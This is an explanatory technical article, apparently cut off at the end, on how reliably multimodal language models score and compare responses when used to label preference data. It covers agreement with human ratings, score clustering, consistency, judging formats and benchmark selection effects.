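# How reliably multimodal AI models score responses, and what this means for building preference datasets

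## Why multimodal models are asked to label preference data

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or audio, as input along with text. Such a model can give many different answers to the same question about a photograph, some better than others. To train it towards the better ones, developers collect preference data made up of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. The person or model that supplies the label is called the annotator. Human labels are slow to collect, so developers often use an existing MLLM as the annotator. The quality of the dataset then depends on how well that model judges responses.

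Developers use preference data to build reward models and judge models. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which helps to train other models or select their outputs. "Judge model" is a broader term for any model that assesses other models' responses in words, scores or choices. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind of multimodal reward model as a multimodal large language model whose text output layer is replaced by a small network that outputs a single number. This kind of model runs fast but gives no reasons for its scores. Judge models that can still write can explain a choice before making it, but this takes more computation.

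### Four chairs, two answers

Suppose a photograph shows a dining room with four chairs, one of them half hidden behind the table. The prompt is "How many chairs are in this room?" Answer A is "There are four chairs, all around the table." Answer B is "This bright, tidy dining room has three chairs. They stand around a polished wooden table with a vase of flowers at its centre." B is longer and more pleasant to read, but it gets the count wrong, so the correct label is that A is better. An annotator that misses the half-hidden chair will probably choose B.

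The example is invented, but real answers contain the same kind of error. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 1,250 difficult preference pairs, and people tagged the type of error in 895 of them. Of those, 60 had counting errors and 531 had errors about whether an object is in the picture, so an answer that described a dog under the table when there was none would have been a more typical example.

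### Scores, choices and rankings

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a multimodal annotator can judge responses. In scoring, the annotator rates each response separately from 1 to 5. In pair comparison, it reads two responses together and picks the better one or declares a tie. In batch ranking, it orders several responses from best to worst, with no ties. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still used the same three formats.

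In the dining room example, scoring might give A a 5 and B a 2, while pair comparison would give only "A". The format also affects how easily a model can notice a mistake. When both answers are in one prompt, the difference between "four" and "three" suggests that at least one count is wrong, and the model doesn't have that cue when it scores B alone.

Most reward models train on pairs, so scores and rankings need converting. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together in training. The pair count of such a dataset therefore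 overstates how many independent judgements it holds.

Scores can be turned into preference pairs by comparing the scores of two responses to the same instruction. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, to score four responses to each instruction from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the response matches the image) and ethical considerations. They averaged the three scores, labeled the response with the higher average in each pair as better, and discarded ties. This produced 399,400 pairs from 82,400 instructions. Four responses make six pairs, so the maximum was about 494,000, and discarded ties may account for much of the difference.

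Averaging can hide an important error. Suppose A scores 3 for helpfulness because it is curt, and 5 for both faithfulness and ethics. B scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness because of the miscount, and 5 for ethics. Both average 4.33, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. If B's faithfulness score were one point higher, B would be labeled the better answer even though the annotator noticed a problem with it.

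A pair also doesn't record the size of the gap between the two scores, so 5 against 4 and 5 against 1 produce the same label. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a project on text-only models, kept some of that information by using the difference between the two scores as a margin in the training loss.

### What one label does in training

The usual way to learn from a pair goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their qualities. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

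loss = −log sigmoid( r(better) − r(worse) )

Here r(better) is the score the reward model gives the response labelled as better, and r(worse) is the score it gives the other one. The model takes the prompt and the image as input along with each response. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving one half. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

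Suppose a partly trained reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1. If the label correctly prefers A, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. The model's estimated probability that A wins is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, and the loss is −log(0.881) = 0.127. If the label is reversed, the difference becomes 1 − 3 = −2, sigmoid(−2) is 0.119, and the loss is 2.127.

Training changes the reward model in proportion to the slope of this loss, which is sigmoid(difference) − 1. The slope is −0.119 for the correct label and −0.881 for the reversed one. At this point in training, the reversed label therefore changes the model about seven times as much as the correct one would, and shifts it towards preferring the answer with three chairs. This ratio grows as the reward model gets better at scoring the pair. Correct labels on similar pairs can still outweigh one reversed label, provided the annotator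 does not miss half-hidden chairs every time.

Preference pairs have three main uses:

- In judge training, they are the worked examples from which a reward model learns its numbers or a judge model learns to pick the better response.
- In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on the pairs scores new answers from the model under training, which then changes to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.
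- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, the pairs train the answering model itself, by raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

DPO uses the loss above but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response, divided by the probability that the starting model assigned to it. A reversed chair label therefore directly affects the model that answers questions, with no separate reward model to test first.

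### The case for a model as annotator

Multimodal models are asked to label preference data partly because human annotation is expensive and slow. *MSRL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal reward models, calls the scarcity of human-annotated multimodal preference data a critical bottleneck and new annotation at scale "prohibitively expensive". Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4V's labels at $0.004 a sample, against $0.50 for an earlier dataset with human labels. At those prices the human labels cost 125 times as much, although their text gives a ratio of about 45. The people who checked and classified pairs for VL-RewardBench needed about 65 seconds for each. At that speed, a dataset of VLFeedback's size would take some 7,200 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work.

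Human labels are not fully consistent either. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time. In a check on 200 VLFeedback pairs, people agreed with each other 76% of the time and with GPT-4V equally often. The dataset's makers took this as strong evidence that GPT-4V could stand in for a human annotator.

That inference is weaker than it looks, partly because with 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six points. More importantly, equal rates of disagreement can have different causes. Two people may differ over whether a curt answer is better than a chatty one, while a model differs from both because it has miscounted the chairs in the image. The same paper's appendix includes disagreements in which GPT-4V misread the image. Differences of taste among many people partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a misreading that the model makes every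 time does not.

### The MR. Judge argument, taken apart

*MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Apple, 2025) reports that state-of-the-art MLLMs score responses unreliably. Using them as annotators therefore does not readily produce large, high-quality preference datasets, which makes effective judge models difficult to train. Pi, Bai and colleagues instead build pairs whose better answer they know in advance. According to *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), a judge that ranks responses accurately can itself generate good preference data. The hard part is therefore training the first good judge without such data.

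The sentence sounds like one argument, but it contains three claims, and each can fail without the others.

How reliably a model scores responses depends on the model and the material. Measuring it requires pairs or ratings for which people or a known answer have established what is right. Pi and colleagues base their claim that models score unreliably on VL-RewardBench, and elsewhere in the paper they write only of "potential unreliability". The benchmark's makers kept most of its pairs because several small models had misjudged them, so a low score on these hard pairs does not give the error rate on an ordinary dataset. The models tested also date from 2024, so anyone building a dataset with a newer model has to take new measurements.

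To judge whether an unreliable annotator has produced a poor dataset, we need to look at the finished labels, after any filtering, and at what happens when a model is trained on them. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled, among the datasets with low-quality labels, because the annotator had no reference answers to check against and favoured certain positions or writing styles. Yet after DPO on VLFeedback's pairs, the open model Qwen-VL-Chat improved on every benchmark that the dataset's makers report. Its score on one perception test rose from 1,439 to 1,540. When they instead labelled the longest response as the better one, the score fell to 1,334, which suggests that GPT-4V's labels carried information that response length alone did not.

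The remaining claim, that good judges are hard to train without large, high-quality datasets, can be tested by training the same model on different datasets and comparing the resulting judges. Zhang and colleagues did this with more than ten datasets. The judges varied widely in quality, and dataset size did not explain the differences. Among the text-only datasets, training on 348,000 pairs from SHP gave an average score of 54.9 on multimodal judging benchmarks, while training on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected for their large score gaps gave 71.5. The best multimodal dataset in the comparison gave 74.0, and part of it came from VLFeedback, with labels from GPT-4V.

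The choice of data clearly matters, but a very large multimodal dataset may not be necessary, since text-only pairs came within three points of the best result. Model-made labels can evidently still produce a useful judge. The comparison doesn't show how much of the variation comes from wrong labels, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. The 74.0 average may also be inflated, because VL-RewardBench, one of the tests behind it, took some of its pairs from VLFeedback.

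### The builder's decisions, in order

Someone who has to build a preference dataset, or decide whether to trust one, can work through the problem roughly as follows.

1. Decide what the judge is for, and write down what "better" means before collecting any labels. For the dining room, that means saying whether a correct count outranks a fuller description. The choice between scores, pair comparisons and rankings belongs here too.
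2. Pick a candidate annotator and test it, in the chosen format, on a sample of the dataset's own material with answers that people have checked.
3. Read the wrong labels and look for what they share. Half-hidden chairs would be one pattern, and a preference for the longer answer another.
4. Estimate what those errors would do to a judge trained on the labels. Some will wash out and some will not.
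5. Choose where the labels will come from, which may differ from one part of the dataset to another. Model labels with corrections are the cheapest to obtain for open-ended questions. Constructed pairs, whose better response is known from how somebody made them, avoid the annotator's misjudgements, but *DT2IT-MRM* warns that reward models can learn the pattern of the edit in place of the error. Human labels cost the most, and people disagree.
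6. Decide which pairs people should label with the hours available, and how many of those to keep out of training so that there is something left to test the judge on.

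## Testing a model's scores against human ratings

The most direct way to test a candidate annotator is to have people and the model rate the same responses, then measure how closely the ratings agree. Chen and colleagues did this with eleven multimodal models and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The best model compared two answers fairly well, but all eleven were much weaker at scoring a single answer. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are out of date. The types of scoring error the study found are more useful, because someone building a dataset can check a newer model for each of them.

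### How the 2024 study worked

Chen and colleagues took 4,414 prompts, each an image with an instruction, from 14 existing datasets, most of which contributed 300. They used ten of the datasets in the original study and added the other four during peer review. The images included everyday photographs, charts, infographics, maths diagrams, AI-generated pictures and web pages.

Six models answered the prompts, usually four models to a prompt, producing about 17,000 responses. The researchers split these into three non-overlapping groups, one for each judging format: 5,883 responses to score, 8,256 pairs to compare and 1,470 sets to rank.

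Six of the paper's authors independently supplied the human judgements. They were told to ignore the length of a response, its position and the name of the model behind it. People from one research field probably share more assumptions than the general public does, so a judge meant for ordinary users would need other raters as well. In a side check, ten annotators reviewed 50 of GPT-4's pair comparisons. They mostly agreed on whether each choice was correct, but diverged when rating the quality of the model's written analysis on a scale. People also seem to find scales harder to use consistently than yes-or-no judgements.

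The scoring prompt required a single number from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) covering relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and level of detail. Because accuracy was only one of five criteria, a judge that noticed the wrong count in answer B about the dining room could still justify a score of 3. Most of the models wrote a short analysis before the score. LLaVA and CogVLM, two open models, could not follow that format and gave only the score.

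Each format had its own measure of agreement. For scoring, the researchers used the Pearson correlation between human scores h and model scores m:

r = Σ(h − mean h)(m − mean m) / √( Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(m − mean m)² )

A value of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a judge that gave every response one point more than people did would still get 1.

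For pair comparison, the metric was accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model and the human annotator reached the same verdict. It was calculated once with ties as a possible verdict and once without.

The researchers compared each model ranking with the human one by writing both as strings of letters, such as ABCD, and counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's string into the human one. They divided this count by the string's length, so 0 means identical rankings. A random order of four responses averages about 0.66. The measure is crude because it can give small and large mistakes the same score. If the human ranking is ABCD, a model that swaps the top two responses (BACD) and a model that puts the best response last (BCDA) are both two edits away, which gives 0.5.

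### The results for GPT-4V and its contemporaries

The table gives averages over the 14 datasets. Gemini's cover 13, because it would not process the AI-generated pictures.

| Judge | Scoring: correlation with people | Pair accuracy, with ties | Pair accuracy, without ties | Ranking distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.615 | 0.432 |
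| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.504 | 0.597 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34b | 0.184 | 0.460 | 0.648 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 0.438 | 0.644 | 0.486 |

GPT-4V led in every column, but a correlation of 0.490 means that a linear fit to its scores would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human scores. Qwen-VL-Chat, the weakest judge, averaged −0.014, so its scores had essentially no relation to the human ones.

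Correlation with human scores varied widely between kinds of material. For GPT-4V it was 0.645 on charts and on infographics but only 0.185 on web pages, so the model's average would have been a poor guide for someone labelling answers about screenshots. That average was 0.557 over the ten original datasets and 0.324 over the four later ones.

Versions of the same model can also differ in how reliably they score responses. Chen and colleagues tested a second Gemini version, called Gemini-1.0-Pro-latest, which averaged 0.157 in scoring, about half the other version's result. Its pair accuracy without ties was 0.345, compared with 0.615 for the other version. A dataset builder who changes the version of an annotator partway through a project therefore needs to test it again.

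In another check, people read each judgement and said whether they agreed with it. On the ten original datasets, they agreed with 69.9% of GPT-4V's scores and 67.7% of Gemini's. The two models look almost equal on this test, although GPT-4V's scores correlated far better with human scores. This is probably because a score of 4 rarely seems wrong enough to reject when people are only asked whether they agree with it. People who check a model's scores should give their own scores before they see the model's.

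### Scores that crowd around 4

Gemini gave most responses a score of about 4 and seldom used 1 or 2, and LLaVA and CogVLM did much the same. For Qwen-VL-Max and the smaller Qwen-VL-Plus, 80% of the scores were 4 or 5. GPT-4V spread its scores more evenly, much as the human annotators did. Chen and colleagues guess that the other models saw too many favourable and too few unfavourable judgements in training.

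Closely clustered scores are a particular problem for preference data, because two responses with the same score produce no label. Suppose people score five responses to one prompt 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation is 0.71, higher than any in the table above, but six of the ten possible pairs are ties. The table below compares this model with two others.

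| Model's scores for the five responses | Correlation | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.71 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 0.70 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The first two models have nearly the same correlation, but one produces four labels and the other ten. A builder therefore can't use correlation alone to predict how many labels a model will produce or how many of them will be wrong. Turning the scores into pairs and counting both is a better test.

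The missing labels also limit what a judge can learn from the dataset. All four pairs left from the first model include the best response, so none of them compares a response people scored 4 with one they scored 1.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured this effect on a much larger scale, though only for text. They used 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 judge models score each response separately. They counted how often the preferred response scored strictly higher and how often it scored at least as high; the difference is the share of ties. The dataset's labels came from GPT-4, not people, so both figures measure the judges' agreement with GPT-4.

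| Judge | Scale | Correct order | Wrong order | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 7.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 12.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 16.9% | 44.2% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 14.1% | 69.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 31.9% | 33.8% |

On the five-point scale, even Llama 3 70B failed to separate more than two pairs in five. A longer scale reduces ties, but the extra labels are less accurate than the original ones. On a ten-point scale, Llama labelled another 15.4% of the pairs, and about 72% of those extra labels were correct, compared with 87% of its labels on the five-point scale. InternLM's extra labels were no better than chance, and Qwen's were wrong more often than right. Sometimes a model ties two responses because it can't reliably tell which is better, and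 a finer scale doesn't help in those cases.

Girrbach and colleagues think judges score generously because most responses look good on their own. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

### Asking for the same score again

An annotator that scores the same response differently each time adds noise to the labels. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4V and Gemini each judging question six times and called the result consistent if at least four verdicts were identical.

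| Judge | Scoring | Pair comparison | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.611 | 0.675 | 0.418 |
| Gemini | 0.054 | 0.547 | 0.338 |

Rankings are at a disadvantage here because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways. Gemini's 0.054 for scoring stands out, but the threshold makes its scores look less consistent than they are. The study also reports an average consistency of 0.531 for Gemini's scores. If this is the average share of runs that produced the most common score, that score came up in about three of six runs, just short of the four needed to pass. Scores can cluster around 4 and still vary between 3, 4 and 5 from one run to the next.

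This variation in scores produces meaningless preference labels. For example, two equally good responses might each get a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 a quarter of the time. If the model scores each response once, the two scores will differ in 62.5% of cases. The dataset then records a preference for a response that scored higher only by chance.

Repeating every score and taking the mean reduces this noise, at the price of more computation. Girrbach and colleagues tested a shortcut for models that reveal the probabilities behind their output. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible number. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives a fractional score:

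score = Σ i × p(i)

A model might give one response a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The most likely score for both is 4. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.3 and 3.9, which breaks the tie, and the result is the same on every run.

Across ten text benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.76 to 0.80 and that of Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, from 0.74 to 0.80. But the accuracy of Qwen3 14B fell from 0.74 to 0.64, and Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the modified prompt at all. For the comparison, ties between ordinary scores were broken at random. The method is worth testing on a multimodal annotator before using it there.

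Consistency is also a poor measure of how well a judge can separate responses. Qwen2.5 70B was among the most consistent of the 12 text judges, giving its most common score in 70–80% of runs, but it gave both responses the same score in half of the pairs.

### Three more steps of reasoning

In the standard set-up, GPT-4V and Gemini wrote one analysis and then gave a verdict. Chen and colleagues also tried a longer version in which the judge first worked through the image and the instruction in three steps. The extra steps made the models' scores agree much less with human scores. GPT-4V's average correlation with human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299 on the ten original datasets. Gemini's fell from 0.33 to 0.15 on the nine of those datasets that have Gemini figures for both versions.

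Pair comparison suffered too. GPT-4V's accuracy without ties dropped from 0.806 to 0.728, and Gemini's from 0.723 to 0.377.

Surprisingly, the extra steps reduced hallucinations, meaning statements in the analysis with no basis in the image or text. On a subset of difficult cases, hallucinations in scoring fell by a third to a half. The researchers' explanation is that a mistake in an early step has more influence later, so fewer mistakes can do more damage. For example, a judge that miscounts the chairs in an image before it reads the answers will then mark down the correct one.

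Reasoning may still help with a current model. GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 predate models trained to reason at length, and the study tested only one way of splitting up the task. The result does show that builders need to measure whether a longer analysis helps, as they would with any other change to the annotator.

### Scoring or comparing

Chen and colleagues concluded that multimodal models are closer to people when they compare than when they score. The figures usually quoted for this are 0.773 and 0.490, but one is an accuracy and the other a correlation. A rough conversion is possible. If human and model scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that they put two responses in the same order is

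1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.490 this gives 0.66. Comparison is still about 11 points better, and scoring would also lose some labels to ties.

Even this gap is uncertain, because the two formats used different responses and the correlation mixes responses to different prompts. A judge can achieve a respectable correlation by recognising hard questions and giving every answer to them a low score. This does not help it choose between the responses in a preference pair, since both answer the same prompt.

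The remaining problem is that many of the comparisons may not have required the image. On a sample of about a tenth of the data, the researchers removed the images and had GPT-4V judge from the text alone. Its pair accuracy without ties was 0.868, and replacing each image with a detailed description raised it only to 0.878. The description made a much larger difference for scoring, where it raised the correlation from 0.299 to 0.435. Evidently, a judge can often tell which of two answers is better without the image, using clues such as a contradiction or a muddled argument. Running the annotator once on the test pairs without images shows how many of them require the image.

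A later test with trained judges had the opposite result. Li and colleagues used the hard pairs of VL-RewardBench to evaluate two versions of LLaVA-Critic, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to judge. The version that scored each answer separately chose the right answer in 52.9% of pairs, and the version that compared the two answers did so in 47.4%. The model they were both built from, which had not been trained to judge, was right in about 38%. These figures cover only the pairs for which the researchers could extract a score from the output.

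This test used the same pairs and the same measure for both formats, which makes it a fairer comparison than the one from 2024. But most of the hard pairs are in the benchmark because small models, including a close relative of LLaVA-Critic, got them wrong when comparing the two answers, so these pairs will tend to make comparison look bad. The results by category fit this explanation. The scoring version was 9.1 points ahead on hallucination questions, which were filtered this way, while the comparing version did better on reasoning questions, which weren't, and reached 60.0% there.

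The two findings don't really contradict each other, because one concerns models that follow a prompt and the other concerns models specially trained in a single format. Such training can make a judge quite dependent on that format. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges on yes-or-no questions about single images, such as whether an image was unsafe, and then asked them to choose between two images. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance over the possible answers and has a maximum of 100.

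Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, raised a model's score from 72.78 to 89.49 on a test of judging whether single images were unsafe. When the same model had to pick the safer of two images, a task it had not been trained on, it scored 49.40, down from 73.07 before the training. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reasoning its way to a correct verdict, scored 82.23. These models judged images rather than answers about images, so the evidence for preference data is indirect.

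*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, a recent paper, also suggests that reinforcement learning transfers better between formats. It reports that rewarding one 7-billion-parameter judge for ranking responses in the correct order improved the accuracy of its single scores by 15%.

When scoring and pairwise comparison are similarly accurate, the number of model calls may decide which to use. With four responses to a prompt, scoring takes four calls and comparing every pair takes six. With eight responses, scoring takes 8 and comparison takes 28. If the annotator has a position bias, each pair also needs to be compared in both orders, which doubles the number of comparison calls. For a prompted model, a sensible first step is to try both formats on the same few hundred checked pairs, convert the scores into preferences, and count the correct labels, wrong labels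 and ties for each format. A model trained specifically as a judge should normally keep the format it was trained on.

### Scoring several responses at once

It is also possible to give each response a number while the model has the others in view. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model that does this. They place the image, the prompt and all the responses in one long input, with a marker between responses. A small network then turns the model's internal state at the end of each response into a score. For N responses, training minimises

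loss = −log( exp(r_best) / Σ exp(r_i) )

where r_best is the score of the response that people liked most, and the sum runs over all N scores. With two responses this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so scores of 3 and 1 again give 0.127. If two more responses with scores of 0 join them, the loss rises to 0.211. The formula uses only the identity of the best response and ignores the order of the rest.

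The model processes its input from left to right, so it can use all the other responses when it scores the last one, but none of them when it scores the first. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to keep the model from learning to favour a position.

They trained two small base models this way, and trained each again to score responses separately. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, the judge had to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25%.

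| Base model | Scoring | Image pairs (mean of three benchmarks) | Video pairs | Best of four, images | Best of four, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Together | 74.9 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 47.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | Separately | 61.4 | 60.8 | 41.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Together | 73.2 | 64.9 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Separately | 76.6 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 |

Joint scoring helped both models choose among four responses. On pairs of answers about images, it helped Molmo2 a great deal, but Qwen3-VL did slightly better with separate scores on all three benchmarks. The best format may therefore differ between models, even those of the same size and with the same kind of training.

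The saving in computation is clearer. An image or video usually takes up most of the input, and separate scoring processes it again for every response. With four responses, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast.

### Results from newer models

Yang and colleagues also tested general models from 2025 on their best-of-four benchmarks. For the image benchmark, people ranked responses to 240 prompts. GPT-5 picked the same best response as people in 87.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.2%. Picking the best of four responses is demanding, and the results suggest considerable progress since GPT-4V, although the prompts and the measure are too different for a direct comparison. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written some of the responses, so a preference for their own work could have raised or lowered their figures.

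All three models scored close to 50% on the video benchmark. Inconsistent human judgments may partly explain these low scores. The human rankings came from about 94,000 crowdsourced comparisons, which contradicted one another so often that the researchers removed 22% of the combined preferences to get a consistent order.

Results on the original task, giving a single score to a single response, are harder to compare across generations of models. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, which still used Chen and colleagues' benchmark in 2026, reports that its trained judge matches leading commercial models at scoring. That comparison doesn't show how closely either the judge or the commercial models match human ratings, which someone building a preference dataset would still need to know.

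The most favourable report on scoring comes from a small study. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro and three people score three models' answers to 280 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. They describe the agreement between the judge and the people as strong. For each of text, audio, video and images, the judge ranked the models in the same order as the people's average scores did.

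That evidence does not carry over well to preference labelling. Only 50 of the 280 questions involved images, and 130 were text alone. The judge was also given the correct answer to each question, which an annotator of open-ended responses usually lacks. And the agreement is between average scores for each model. If people give two responses 1 and 5 and the judge gives both a 3, the averages match, but the judge's scores don't show which response is better.

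In Shih and colleagues' table, the judge rated Gemini 2.5, a model from its own family, 0.10 to 0.54 points above the average human rating in all four media, although they describe the judge as slightly stricter than people. It rated the other two models about the same as people did or lower. With so few questions, this could be chance, or the judge may give strong answers more credit than people do. If the judge does favour Gemini, a dataset that pairs Gemini's answers with other models' answers would contain labels biased towards Gemini, even though the judge ranked the three models correctly.

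## Testing a model on pairs that people have labelled

One way to test an annotator is to give it pairs that people have already labelled and count how often it picks the same response as they did. Guessing would score 50%. Several public benchmarks offer such pairs, which saves a builder from collecting labels, but the scores depend heavily on which pairs the makers kept. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 62.4% on VL-RewardBench, 71.5% on Multimodal RewardBench and 59.7% on its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2. The three tests may not have used the same release of GPT-4o, but the choice of pairs is a likelier reason for the 12-point spread.

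### How VL-RewardBench found its hard pairs

Li and colleagues built VL-RewardBench in 2024 to distinguish between strong judges, so they looked for pairs that models get wrong. They started with five existing preference datasets, two of general questions and three focused on hallucination. Four small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged every pair three times, with the two answers in random order. The researchers kept a pair only if each model chose the wrong answer in most of its attempts, which left 3,785 pairs.

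Three authors then checked these pairs by hand, and two more reviewed the result. They removed pairs in which the label looked wrong, both answers were wrong, or the answers differed only in style. They also removed blurred images and questions that needed specialist knowledge. This left only 932 pairs, about one in four. The result matters for anyone who audits a dataset by looking for labels that models disagree with, because even when four models disagreed with a label, the problem was often with the pair.

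The benchmark's other 318 pairs test reasoning and were chosen without using the small models. GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered exam and maths questions with known solutions. The researchers paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them against the solutions. When both answers were correct, the checkers were instructed to consult GPT-4o's verdict, which may have given GPT-4o an advantage as a judge. It has the highest reasoning score of all the models tested.

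The table shows accuracy in per cent. Each verdict is the majority of five runs. The last column is the macro average, the mean of the three category accuracies, so the 749 hallucination pairs do not outweigh the 183 general ones.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
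| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

### Why some judges did worse than a coin

Qwen2-VL-72B was one of the strongest open models of its time, yet it scored 43.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Much of this is because some of the pairs were filtered for model failures. On the reasoning pairs, which were not filtered this way, it scored 58.0%, so its low average comes entirely from the other two categories. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models used for filtering, so its low score of 19.1% on hallucination was almost inevitable. Qwen2-VL-72B probably makes some of the same mistakes.

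Filtering alone can't push an unrelated judge below 50%, though. If the four small models had all failed on these pairs through unlucky guesses, a fifth model that also guessed would still be right half the time. But three models that weren't used in the filtering did much worse on the hallucination pairs. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision scored 22.4%, Mistral's Pixtral scored 25.9%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5%. Something in these pairs must lead quite different models to the same wrong answer, so the benchmark is a good place to look for errors that many models share.

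One of the benchmark's examples, a question about how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has, closely resembles the dining room example. The correct answer is three of each, while the wrong answer lists two sinks and four mirrors, then adds sensor taps and a row of hand dryers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the wrong answer and described it as more accurate and more informative.

The voting also pushes scores further from 50%. If a judge is right in 40% of single runs on every pair, and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 32% of the time. Under the same conditions, a judge that is right in 60% of single runs would score 68%.

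### Random pairs from the same datasets

To check how much the selection matters, Li and colleagues drew new pairs at random from the five source datasets, once in equal numbers from each and once in the benchmark's own proportions, and had six models judge them. The table gives the results for five of the models, in per cent. Each figure for hard pairs is the mean of the general and hallucination accuracies, because the random pairs included no reasoning questions.

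| Judge | Hard pairs | Random pairs, benchmark's shares | Random pairs, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.6 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 31.5 | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.3 | 66.5 | 68.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro looks almost perfect on the random pairs and mediocre on the hard ones. The two Gemini models score almost the same on random pairs but about eight points apart on hard pairs, which is why hard pairs are useful in a benchmark. The two random samples give similar results, so the hard pairs are difficult because of the filter, not the mix of datasets.

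It would be tempting to take 95% as Gemini's accuracy on ordinary preference data. But the labels on the random pairs came with the source datasets, and the appendix that reports the check describes no further review by people. Those labels have very different origins:

- WildVision records the votes of people who used an online demonstration.
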